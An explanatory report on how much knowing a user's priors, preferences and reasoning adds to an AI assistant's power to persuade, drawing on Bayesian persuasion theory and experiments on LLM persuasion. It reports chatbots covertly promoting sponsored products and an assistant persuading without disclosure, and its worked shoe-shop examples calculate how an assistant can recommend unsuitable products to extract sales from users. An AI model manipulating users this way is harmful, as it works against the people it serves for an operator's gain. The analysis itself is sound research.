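# How much knowing a user's beliefs adds to an AI's power to persuade

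## What a persuader can know about a user, and how persuasion is measured

Personalized persuasion means choosing what to tell someone according to what that person already thinks, wants or finds convincing. Salespeople, doctors and canvassers do it face to face. An AI assistant can do it with every user it talks to, and one with a memory feature can draw on things the user mentioned weeks earlier. Research on how much this helps an assistant persuade comes partly from information design and partly from experiments. Information design is a branch of game theory that studies what an informed party should reveal to influence someone else's decision. In the experiments, researchers measure what changes after people read messages or talk to chatbots. Both kinds of research involve a *sender*, who chooses what information to provide, and a *receiver*, who gets it and then decides. In this report,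 the sender is usually an AI system, or whoever directs it, and the receiver is its user.

Suppose an online shop's assistant recommends an air purifier to two people with hay fever, and the shop earns money if they buy it. Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that the purifier would relieve her symptoms, while Ben puts his chance at 50%.

Assistants in this position can have a good deal of influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had about 2,000 e-book readers pick a title to keep. Of the readers who used a chatbot with instructions to promote certain books, 61.2% picked one of those books, compared with 22.4% of readers who used an ordinary search page. How much more influence the shop's assistant could gain by knowing Ana and Ben depends on what it knows about them.

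### Prior, preferences and way of reasoning

Ana's 20% and Ben's 50% are their *priors*. A prior is the probability a receiver gives a claim before hearing from the sender, and the *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule is the standard rule for calculating the posterior from the prior and the evidence.

Suppose the assistant shows both users a favorable report from an independent laboratory, and suppose such reports turn up for 80% of purifiers that work and for 20% of purifiers that don't. From Ana's point of view, the chance that the machine works and gets a good report is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The chance that it doesn't work and gets a good report anyway is 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.16. Her posterior is the first figure as a share of both:

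0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 50%

The same sum for Ben gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%.

Whether Ana and Ben buy also depends on their preferences. If the purifier costs £120 and each of them values relief from hay fever at £200, buying is worthwhile on average once the chance that the machine works reaches 120/200, or 60%. This is the *threshold*, the lowest posterior at which the receiver does what the sender wants. Ben buys because his posterior is 80%, but Ana's is only 50%, so she doesn't. If her symptoms were bad enough to make relief worth £300 to her, her threshold would be 40% and she would buy.

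A person's prior and threshold together determine how strong the evidence has to be. If we measure the strength of evidence by how many times more likely it is when the claim is true than when it is false, then by Bayes' rule the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the strength. To reach 60%, Ben needs evidence with a strength of 1.5, while Ana needs 6. The laboratory report has a strength of 4, which is enough for Ben but not for Ana. A second independent report of the same strength would bring Ana to 80%.

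So far Ana and Ben have followed Bayes' rule to the letter, as the receiver does in Bayesian persuasion, the standard model in information design. Real people often give evidence less than its due weight, particularly when it comes from an algorithm. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, describe such a receiver with a simple formula. The receiver ends up believing

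α × (the posterior under Bayes' rule) + (1 − α) × (the prior)

where α is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule and 0 for someone who ignores the evidence altogether. With an α of one half, Ana responds to two good reports by moving from 20% to 50%, when Bayes' rule would have taken her to 80%. Turning the formula around gives the posterior that the evidence would have to justify under Bayes' rule before she buys: prior + (threshold − prior)/α. For Ana this is 0.2 + 0.4/0.5 = 1. She would need certainty, and if her α were any lower, nothing the assistant could show her would be enough. Ben, discounting just as heavily, needs evidence that justifies 70%, and a single report still clears that. This is only one way of departing from Bayes' rule. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) covers a whole family of receivers who behave as if they first worked out the correct posterior and then bent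 it.

Prior, preferences and way of reasoning are easy to confuse because any of them can lead a user to refuse. Ana may turn the purifier down because she doubts that it works, because relief isn't worth £120 to her, or because she discounts whatever a shop's chatbot tells her. More evidence helps if she doubts the purifier, but does little if she objects to the price. If she distrusts the chatbot, it would do better to send her to a source she trusts. Theorists therefore treat these cases separately. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) distinguishes earlier work on unknown priors and unknown preferences from the further complication of a receiver with a private source of information that the sender can't see. For example, Ana's neighbor may own the same machine. The *receiver's type* is everything about a receiver that affects the response to a message.

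Companies seldom know a user's type. They are more likely to have an age, a postcode, a level of education, and perhaps a score from a personality questionnaire. How well these indicate the type depends on the question. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) measured how much of the variation in people's answers demographic and similar variables explain. These variables explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation when the task was to label pieces of text, and more than 70% in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. A campaign might therefore learn a lot about a voter from demographic data that would be almost useless to a shop trying to predict Ana's view of air purifiers.

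People's own words tend to reveal more about them than demographics do. *InterviewSim* (2026) describes earlier research in which simulated respondents built from two-hour interviews matched the real people's attitudes much better than those built from demographics alone. Language models can infer political preferences from even a single tweet, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024).

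If researchers give a chatbot someone's age, sex and party and find that it persuades no better, they have learned that those details did little to help that chatbot. Knowing the person's actual beliefs could still help it more.

### How experiments measure persuasion

People's opinions change over time, and their answers to the same question vary slightly from day to day, so asking them before and after a message can't show whether the message had an effect. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to receive either the message or, in a control group, an unrelated one. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the message.

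Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used this design on a large scale. Participants in the UK first rated a policy stance, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Software then randomly matched each participant with either a persuader or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about something non-political. After a text conversation of two to ten turns, participants rated the stance again. The effect is the difference between the persuaded and control groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings.

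Researchers report that gap in percentage points (pp). An effect of 8 pp means that the persuaded group finished, on average, 8 points further along the 100-point scale than the control group. It does not mean that 8% of them changed their minds. The average could be the same whether everyone shifted a little or a few people shifted a lot.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) sort the outcomes in this field into attitudes, intentions and behavior. They warn that asking people how persuasive a message seems, a common shortcut, may overstate its real effect. To measure behavior rather than survey answers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to an AI raised donations by about 17 pence per person,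 and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 6 pence.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that an AI's effect on attitudes, which is much easier to measure, predicts its effect on behavior. In the second experiment, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures; the correlation was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. Prompting the AI to supply facts about the issue worked well for changing attitudes but ranked last of eight strategies for getting signatures.

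The same researchers also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The value of knowing someone's prior view therefore depends on the sender's goal. A sender trying to change minds would look for people who don't yet support the petition, but might do better to approach supporters instead when trying to collect signatures.

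### Compared with what?

Suppose the shop's assistant knows both priors, and that Ana and Ben give evidence its full weight. It shows Ben one laboratory report and Ana two, and both buy a purifier. Neither would have bought one without a message, but both would have bought one after a generic message containing both reports. Knowing their priors therefore added no sales, even though the personalized messages sold two more purifiers than no message would have.

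An experiment that compares a personalized message with no message can't show how much the personalization adds, because its result combines the effect of receiving any persuasive message with the effect of fitting the message to the person. To isolate the second effect, researchers have to compare the personalized message with a generic one. The generic message has to be good, since almost any message looks well tailored next to a weak one. Knowing about the user helps only when the best message differs from person to person.

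The e-book experiment shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. The gap between the promoting chatbot and the search page was 38.8 points, but the two groups differed in both the chat format and the instruction to persuade. Salvi and colleagues therefore included a chatbot that listed the sponsored books first and described them neutrally. With that chatbot, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, so 34.4 points can be attributed to the instruction to persuade. To measure what knowledge of the reader adds, they would have needed another group with the promoting chatbot, the same instruction and a profile of each reader.

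*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) tests an AI assistant that tries to influence how much players in groups of five contribute to a common project. In the personalized version, the assistant's prompt includes each player's Social Value Orientation, a measure of how much weight someone gives to other people's gains relative to their own. The generic version uses the same prompt without this information, so any difference in results must come from including it.

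Yazan (2026) argues in *Personalized to Persuade* that persuasion experiments should routinely include an untailored assistant. The study used 407 participants and a fictional scenario on which nobody had prior opinions. Its results suggested that people were more willing to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, even when the assistant had not adapted anything to them. Researchers who leave out the untailored assistant risk crediting personalization with persuasion that any assistant would have achieved. In political conversations where researchers have made the comparison, personalization has added less than one percentage point, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

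### How persuasive AI is without a profile

In 2025 it was still unclear whether language models persuaded better than people. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies they had found by May of that year and saw almost no difference between the two. Only one of the twelve comparisons in their data involved a personalized model.

The June 2026 comparison by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, which covers nearly 19,000 conversations, found AI clearly more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters, who included world championship competitors, moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points (pp) relative to the control group. AI systems moved it by 4.6 pp more, or about 13 pp in all. Canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 pp, 5.9 pp less than AI.

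These results probably overstate what a chatbot could do in ordinary life, because researchers paid the participants to sit through a conversation, typically for 14 minutes. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks getting someone's attention in the first place is the harder problem. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an assistant argued for an assigned side on universal basic income without disclosing that it was doing so, and this had little effect on users' views.

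The models that beat the debaters apparently had no information in advance about the people they were talking to. The researchers instructed every model in the opinion experiments to persuade by providing information, and they describe no step that passed a participant's age, politics or starting opinion to the model. The models did get some information from what participants chose to type, over a median of seven turns, so they could answer an objection once someone had raised it.

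The AI models' advantage over human debaters seems to have come from the number of facts they gave. An unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, the number fell to about 12, and coached debaters could match them. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect, and controlling for it left no clear difference between the two groups. This correlation can't prove that the facts caused the persuasion, but it fits with the result of slowing the models down. Personalization therefore has to improve on a fast, well-informed generic conversation that already moves opinion by about 13 percentage points without a profile of the user.

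## The value of knowing a receiver's beliefs and preferences

An experiment can measure how much one chatbot gained from one set of personal details, but not the most it could have gained from them. To find that maximum, theorists model a sender that makes the best possible use of what it knows, and compare its results with and without knowledge of the receiver. They usually start from Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

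### Bayesian persuasion

A defendant is either guilty or innocent, and these are the two *states of the world*. The prosecutor and the judge both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict, so she convicts if her probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He has to report honestly whatever he finds, but he decides what to investigate: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness.

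The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation, since guilt is less likely than innocence, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants in every 100 and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees such a result puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

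The general model follows the same order. The sender first announces a signaling policy, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. The sender must then stick to that policy, which theorists call *commitment*. The receiver gets the resulting message, updates by Bayes' rule and acts. Bergemann and Morris (2019) point out in their survey *Information Design* that the sender doesn't have to know the state, as long as the message depends on it. For example, a doctor who orders a diagnostic test is choosing a signaling policy without knowing what is wrong with the patient.

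Bayes' rule requires the receiver's posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, to average to the prior. The judge ends up at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages to the prior of 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only limit on the sender, so for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some policy produces it. The sender can therefore work out which distribution serves it best, then look for a policy that produces it.

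Suppose a graph shows the judge's posterior on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 until the posterior reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1. A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph would rise in a straight line from the origin to the corner of the step at 0.5, then run level. The string traces the *concave envelope* of the payoff. Its height at the prior is the best expected payoff the prosecutor can get, because any point on the sloping part is a mixture of the outcomes at its two ends. At a prior of 0.3, the height is 0.6. Persuasion adds nothing where the envelope touches the graph. A judge who starts at 0.5 or higher convicts anyway, and more evidence could only make her less likely to convict.

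The judge gets no benefit from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right 70 times out of 100. With the investigation, she is right in all 40 acquittals and in 30 of the 60 convictions, which is 70 again. She can't do worse than this because she could always ignore the evidence, as Pan and colleagues note about the classical model.

To hold her to that minimum, the prosecutor had to know both her prior and her threshold. Suppose her threshold is really 0.6. The same investigation raises her belief in guilt only to 0.5, so she convicts nobody. If the prosecutor had known, he could have designed an investigation that pointed to guilt for only two in seven innocent defendants and won 50 convictions. The opposite mistake loses him far fewer convictions. If he prepares for a threshold of 0.6 and hers is 0.5, he gets 50 convictions instead of 60.

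### The value of knowing as a formula

Now suppose the sender faces many receivers of different types. If it knows each receiver's type, it can pick the best policy for each of them. If it knows only how common the types are, it has to pick one policy for everybody. The *value of knowing* is the difference between the two results:

value of knowing = E[max V(π, θ)] − max E[V(π, θ)]

Here θ is the receiver's type, π is the signaling policy, and V(π, θ) is the sender's expected result from that policy on that type. E is the average over types, and "max" means choosing the policy that gives the highest result. The sender chooses a policy after learning the type in the first term and before learning it in the second. The difference can't be negative, since a sender that knows each receiver's type can still use the same policy on all of them.

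Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, call a sender that knows everything the receiver knows *omniscient*. They remark that research had mostly neglected this case, although it is sometimes the most natural one. A bank regulator, for example, can read the same newspapers as the depositors it wants to reassure. Most of the literature has studied senders that can't tell receivers' types apart. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) showed in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* that, for one class of problems, asking receivers for their type doesn't help the sender.

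Work on senders that learn by trial and error uses a related measure, *regret*, which is the gap between what a sender achieves and what it would have achieved with the knowledge it lacked. The size of the regret depends on what that knowledge includes. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, customers consult a review site that the seller can't see. The paper compares the seller with one that knows how reliable the site is, but not what any particular customer read there. An omniscient seller would also know what each customer read, and could do at least as well.

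### A worked example with two kinds of user

Suppose a shop's assistant sells running shoes. One shoe suits 30% of the runners who ask about it, and the assistant can tell which runners it suits from a scan of their feet. The shop earns the same from every pair it sells. The assistant always recommends the shoe to runners it suits. When the shoe doesn't suit a runner, the assistant recommends it anyway with probability x. An honest assistant has x = 0, and one that recommends the shoe to everybody has x = 1. The runners can't interpret the scan, but they know x.

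A runner with prior p expects to get a recommendation with probability p + (1 − p)x. The posterior after a recommendation is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)x)

and the runner buys if this is at least the threshold t. Rearranging gives the highest x at which the runner still acts on the recommendation:

x ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − t)/t]

This reverses the calculation from the air purifier example. A recommendation is 1/x times as likely if the shoe suits the runner as if it doesn't, so its strength as evidence is 1/x. Ana needed evidence with a strength of at least 6, so she would act on a recommendation if x was at most 1/6. Ben needed a strength of only 1.5, so his limit was 2/3.

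The runner's beliefs and preferences matter only through the product on the right-hand side. A runner with a prior of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5 has a limit of 0.25, and so does one with a prior of 0.4 and a threshold of about 0.73. The assistant therefore has no reason to treat them differently. If it learned only their priors, it would wrongly conclude that the second was easier to persuade.

This holds more generally when there are two states and a yes-or-no decision. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) show that a seller can rank all buyer types by how easy they are to convince and never needs more than two messages. With more states or actions, ranking buyers by a single number is no longer enough.

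Now suppose every runner has a threshold of 0.5. Half are doubtful, with a prior of 0.2, and half are hopeful, with a prior of 0.4. None of them would buy without a recommendation. The limit on x is 0.25 for doubtful runners and 0.667 for hopeful ones. If x is within a runner's limit, the chance of a sale is 0.3 + 0.7x. Above the limit, it is zero.

| Policy | Doubtful runners who buy | Hopeful runners who buy | Average |
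|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 for everyone | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| x = 0.25 for everyone | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| x = 0.667 for everyone | 0 | 0.767 | 0.383 |
| x = 0.25 for doubtful, 0.667 for hopeful | 0.475 | 0.767 | 0.621 |

If the assistant can't tell the two types of runner apart, its best choice is x = 0.25, and it sells to 47.5% of runners. Using more messages, such as a strong and a weak recommendation, doesn't improve on this. If the assistant knows each runner's type, it sells to 62.1%. The value of knowing the type is 0.621 − 0.475 = 0.146, a gain of 31%.

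All of the gain comes from hopeful runners, because the assistant was already doing as well as it could with the doubtful ones. Both policies recommend the shoe to every hopeful runner it fits, so the extra sales are all to people it doesn't fit. Say a shoe that fits is worth £50 more than its price to a runner, and one that doesn't fit is worth £50 less. Hopeful runners then gain £6.25 on average under the generic policy and lose £8.33 on average under the personalized one. Theorists call the £6.25 an *information rent*, a benefit that receivers keep because the sender doesn't know their type.

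This is consistent with the rule that persuasion can't leave a Bayesian receiver worse off, because the rule applies when the receiver's prior is correct. Hopeful runners overestimate their chances, so they break even only by their own estimates.

Personalization can also help users in this model. If 80% of the runners are hopeful, the best generic policy is x = 0.667, and the doubtful minority buy nothing. An assistant that knows which runners are doubtful can offer them recommendations they find credible. The purchase rate then rises from 0.613 to 0.708, and doubtful runners gain £6.25 each on average. Pan and colleagues similarly find that a sender's knowledge of how heavily the receiver discounts evidence can leave the receiver better or worse off, and they construct an example of each.

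The value of this knowledge to the shop also depends on the mix of types. It peaks at 0.181 when about 62% of runners are hopeful, because the two generic policies then sell equally well and each misses many possible sales. It falls to 0.029 when only 10% of runners are hopeful.

### What an imperfect profile is worth

Real profiles contain mistakes. Go back to the even split, and suppose the assistant has a profile that labels each runner doubtful or hopeful and is right with probability a. For runners with the doubtful label, x = 0.25 is still the best choice. For those with the hopeful label, the assistant has to choose between x = 0.25, which sells to 47.5% of them whatever their type, and x = 0.667, which sells to 76.7% of those who really are hopeful and to none of the rest. The riskier choice pays off only if

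a × 0.767 > 0.475

which means that a has to be above about 0.62. A profile that is right 60% of the time does contain information about the runners, but it is worth nothing to the shop because the assistant's best policy is the same with or without it.

| Accuracy of the profile | Purchase rate | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.475 | 0% |
| 70% | 0.506 | 21% |
| 80% | 0.544 | 47% |
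| 90% | 0.583 | 74% |
| 100% | 0.621 | 100% |

Even a profile that is 80% accurate yields less than half the full gain. The assistant mislabels 10 doubtful and 10 hopeful runners in every 100. Its recommendations to the 10 doubtful runners are too lenient, so they don't buy, and it loses 4.75 sales on average. It is stricter than necessary with the 10 hopeful runners and loses another 2.9. An assistant that relies on a poor profile can do worse than one with no profile. If it used labels that were 55% accurate, its purchase rate would drop to 0.448.

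Comparing this with real data requires converting accuracy into the share of variation that a profile explains. For two equally common types, a profile with accuracy a explains (2a − 1)² of the variation between them, so the break-even point of 62% corresponds to about 6%. In the persona study described earlier, personal details explained at most 10.6% of the variation in how people labeled text. A profile that explained this much would be right 66% of the time and provide about a ninth of the full gain. If it explained 70% of the variation, as the study found for US election surveys, it would provide nearly four fifths. The comparison is rough because a runner's hopes for a shoe differ from text labels and votes, but it shows how much the value of the same demographic details can vary with the question.

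### When knowing the user is worth nothing

Knowing a user's type has no value whenever the same policy is best for every type. The simplest case is when all users have the same limit. If their limits are close, the value is nearly zero. For example, if the doubtful runners had a prior of 0.2 and the hopeful ones 0.22, telling them apart would raise the purchase rate by only 1.1 percentage points.

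Knowing a user's beliefs also adds nothing if every user is already convinced. Runners with priors of 0.6 and 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5 will buy without any advice, so the assistant's best policy is to tell them nothing. If only some users are convinced, knowing their beliefs is valuable again, because the assistant can tell those users nothing and give evidence to the others.

The value of knowing a receiver's beliefs also depends on the sender's goal. Suppose customers can return shoes that don't fit, and each return costs the shop more than it earns from a sale. The shop then wants to sell only to runners the shoe suits, so its best policy is x = 0. An honest recommendation convinces both doubtful and hopeful runners, as long as they think the shoe has some chance of suiting them. The shop would therefore gain nothing from knowing their beliefs, though it would still need to know about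 their feet.

Some users are also hard to influence even when the sender knows them well. In Bergemann and Morris's 2016 example, a regulator wants to stop a depositor from withdrawing money from a bank that is equally likely to be sound or insolvent. With the example's payoffs, the regulator can reduce the chance of a withdrawal from an insolvent bank to 10% if the depositor has no other information. If the depositor has a private source that is right 70% of the time, the chance is at least 43%, even though the regulator knows what the source reported. Similarly, an assistant that knows a user has read a bad review can't make the user forget it.

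### When the sender and the user disagree

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor and judge start from the same prior. In the shoe example, the assistant and the runners start from different ones. The assistant knows that the shoe suits 30% of runners, while the runners put their chances at 20% or 40%. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the theory to cases like this. In its model, the sender and the receiver know that they disagree, and neither rules out any state that the other thinks possible. They must also agree on how likely each test result is in each state.

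Under these conditions the sender can calculate the receiver's posterior from its own. With two states, the formula is

receiver's posterior odds = sender's posterior odds × (receiver's prior odds / sender's prior odds)

After a recommendation with x = 0.25, for example, the assistant's probability that the shoe fits is 63%, while a doubtful runner's is 50%. With x = 0.667, the assistant's probability is 39% and a hopeful runner's is 50%. The ratio in brackets doesn't depend on which test the sender runs. A sender that has learned a user's prior on a claim can therefore predict how that user will respond to any evidence about it, provided the user follows Bayes' rule and hasn't learned anything else since.

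Alonso and Câmara also show that disagreement gives the sender no new ways of moving the receiver's beliefs. But the two sides differ on how likely each result is, and the sender can exploit this. Their main example is a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and so expects a benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat, who is far more optimistic, gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50 and expects 1.7.

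The politician expects a full trial of the project to lower the bureaucrat's effort from 1.7 to 1.1 on average. But she can instead run a pilot that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's effort falls to 1.5, and if it isn't, his effort rises to 1.83. The politician thinks there is a 90% chance that the benefit isn't 1.5, so she expects an average effort of 0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.8. The bureaucrat thinks that chance is only 60%, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, the same as without the pilot.

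For this the politician needs to know more than that the bureaucrat is an optimist. A second bureaucrat might give the three values probabilities of 0.28, 0.04 and 0.68. He would also expect a benefit of 1.7, but he already thinks 1.5 is very unlikely, so ruling it out would raise his effort only to 1.71. The same pilot would lower the effort the politician expects from him to 1.69. If the politician asked both bureaucrats how good they thought the project was, they would give the same answer, so the politician wouldn't learn which of them to run the pilot for.

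Opportunities like this are common in theory. Alonso and Câmara prove that, under mild conditions on what the sender wants, the sender can gain from some test for almost every pair of priors if there are at least three states and the receiver acts on an expected value. This holds even in cases where no test would help if the two sides shared a prior. The sender doesn't need to know the receiver's prior exactly, because a test that works on one receiver also works on others whose priors are close enough. A generic message can therefore capture much of the benefit when people's beliefs don't vary much.

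### What changes without commitment

The numbers so far assume that the sender sticks to its policy and that users know what the policy is. Suppose the assistant has just scanned a runner whom the shoe doesn't suit. The policy may call for silence, but a recommendation would bring in more money, so if nothing stops the assistant, it will recommend the shoe every time. Dughmi and Xu (2016) explain in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* that a judge who knows the prosecutor always claims guilt will ignore him and go by her prior. Runners who understand the shop's incentives will likewise ignore the assistant. Since neither kind of runner would buy on their prior alone, sales fall to zero, even if the assistant knows exactly what each runner believes.

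The assistant can do better if it can show customers the scan in a form they can check. If it always shows the scan, it sells to the 30% of runners whom the shoe suits. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) relies on the same kind of guarantee, that a sender can secure what it would earn from full disclosure by running a fully informative test. But showing the scan works equally well on doubtful and hopeful runners, so knowing their beliefs again gives the assistant no advantage.

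Partial commitment can either preserve the full value of knowing a runner's beliefs or eliminate it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank that usually publishes its official report, but sometimes has to publish whatever a political leader wants. Investors can't tell which they are reading. Suppose the shop similarly overrides its assistant in 40% of conversations and has it recommend the shoe regardless of the scan. A runner whom the shoe doesn't suit then gets a recommendation at least 40% of the time, which is above the doubtful runners' limit of 25%, so no policy can persuade doubtful runners. The shop can sell only to hopeful runners, and it gains nothing from telling the two kinds apart. If the shop overrides the assistant in fewer than 25% of conversations, it can allow for this in the official policy, and the value of knowing returns to its full 0.146.

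Commitment may be less essential if the evidence is verifiable. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) study a sender that runs tests in private and shows the receiver only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender was able to run. Arieli and Stewart find that the sender can still do as well as it would with commitment if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has some response bad enough to deter the sender from departing from the expected behavior. The second condition always holds when the sender wants only a sale.

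In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the receiver adopts it if they think it is at least 75% likely to be good. With full commitment, the sender would get the product adopted two thirds of the time. Now suppose the sender can run two tests on average. It chooses a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass 20% of the time, repeats it as often as it can, and shows the receiver one pass if it gets any. Taken at face value, a pass would make the product 83% likely to be good. But the receiver allows for failures the sender may be hiding, so their estimate is 75%, just enough for them to adopt the product. The sender again gets the product adopted two thirds of the time. This result might apply to an assistant that cites laboratory results its users can look up, but not to one that only offers an opinion.

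Reputation can sometimes replace commitment. Dughmi and Xu note that a sender who expects many more interactions has to weigh today's sale against its future credibility. Users can't see the instructions an AI assistant's operator gives it, so they would have to work out x from experience, for instance by reading reviews to find out how often the recommended shoes fit. This may make it harder for the assistant to build credibility, even though its instructions are set in advance and it talks to a great many people.

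Personalization makes this harder. If the assistant uses x = 0.25 for doubtful runners and 0.667 for hopeful ones, runners can learn only the average, about 0.46, from other people's experiences. Doubtful runners who take that to be the rate for everyone will stop buying, because it is above their limit. The assistant then sells only to hopeful runners, and its purchase rate is 0.383, below the 0.475 it could get by treating everyone alike. To gain from what it knows about doubtful runners, it would have to convince them that it is stricter with them than with others.

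Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, if the receiver is rational, a sender with commitment does at least as well as it would under any other rules of communication. The shoe shop's purchase rate of 0.621 is therefore an upper bound, and so is the generic rate of 0.475. The difference between two upper bounds isn't necessarily an upper bound, so the value of knowing could in principle be higher or lower in less ideal conditions.

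The model also leaves out the resources needed to gather evidence and get people's attention, and it assumes that users update by Bayes' rule, which many people don't. It doesn't cover users who are wrong about the assistant's policy, either. If runners believe the assistant is completely honest, any recommendation raises their posterior to 100%. An assistant that recommends the shoe to everyone then sells to everyone, so it doesn't need a profile.

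## Persuading someone whose beliefs or reasoning are unknown

In the shoe example, an assistant that couldn't tell doubtful runners from hopeful ones still knew how many of each there were. An assistant at a new shop wouldn't know even that. It could learn over time from what people buy, but it would have to say something to its first customers before then. How much it loses depends on what it doesn't know about them.

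### Choosing a policy without probabilities

A sender that has no idea how common each type is can't maximize its average result, so theorists mostly have it use one of two other standards. Under the *worst-case* standard, the sender picks the policy whose worst result across types is highest. Under the *regret* standard, it picks the policy whose largest regret across types is smallest, where regret is how much the policy loses because the sender doesn't know the type.

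The two standards lead to different advice for the shoe shop. Doubtful runners act on a recommendation if x, the chance that the shop recommends a shoe that doesn't suit them, is at most 0.25. For hopeful runners the limit is 0.667.

| Policy | Doubtful runners who buy | Hopeful runners who buy | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.292 |
| x = 0.667 | 0 | 0.767 | 0 | 0.475 |
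| x = 0.25 for 62% of runners at random, 0.667 for the rest | 0.294 | 0.586 | 0.294 | 0.181 |

The first policy is best under the worst-case standard, and the third is best under the regret standard. The third works only if the assistant tells runners which value of x it is using, for instance by calling its recommendation strong or weak. Strong recommendations convince everyone, while weak ones convince only hopeful runners.

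The figure of 0.181 is also the highest value of knowing for any mix of these two types, as calculated earlier. If a single policy keeps regret to 0.181 or less on every type, its average regret can't exceed 0.181 in any population, so learning everyone's type can't be worth more than that. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* that a minimax theorem applies to their version of the problem. The theorem implies that some mix of types comes arbitrarily close to the bound. Results about the smallest regret therefore give the most that knowledge of the receiver could be worth in any population.

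### Planning for the worst case

Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, applies the worst-case standard to a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior. In one of her examples, a prosecutor must gather evidence before learning which judge will hear the case. If the prosecutor can't rule out any prior, the possible judges include one who is already certain that the defendant is innocent. No evidence would move that judge, so every policy for gathering evidence has a worst result of zero, and the standard doesn't favor any of them.

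Kosterina therefore assumes that the sender knows a minimum probability that the receiver gives to each state. With two states, the lowest possible prior is the worst one for the sender whatever policy it chooses. So the sender designs its policy for a receiver with that prior, as the assistant does when it sets x to 0.25.

With three states, which prior is worst for the assistant can depend on its recommendation policy. Suppose a shoe can fit badly, passably or perfectly, and a runner values these at 0, 1 and 2 and buys if the expected value is at least 1.6. One runner might have ruled out a bad fit and think the other two equally likely, while another might have ruled out a passable fit and think bad and perfect equally likely. If the assistant knew it was talking to the first runner, it could recommend every shoe that fits badly or perfectly and two thirds of those that fit passably. With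 the second, it could recommend every shoe that fits passably or perfectly and a quarter of those that fit badly. To convince either runner without knowing which one it faces, it can recommend every perfect fit but only two thirds of the passable fits and a quarter of the bad ones.

Kosterina shows that this kind of hedging is general. A sender who knows less about the receiver's prior recommends the action in more states, but with lower probability in each. Ignorance always hurts the sender. Receivers do better when the sender doesn't know their prior than when the sender knows it exactly, and she suggests this as a reason to tell prosecutors little about the judge. But if the sender is already uncertain about the prior, adding to that uncertainty can leave receivers worse off too.

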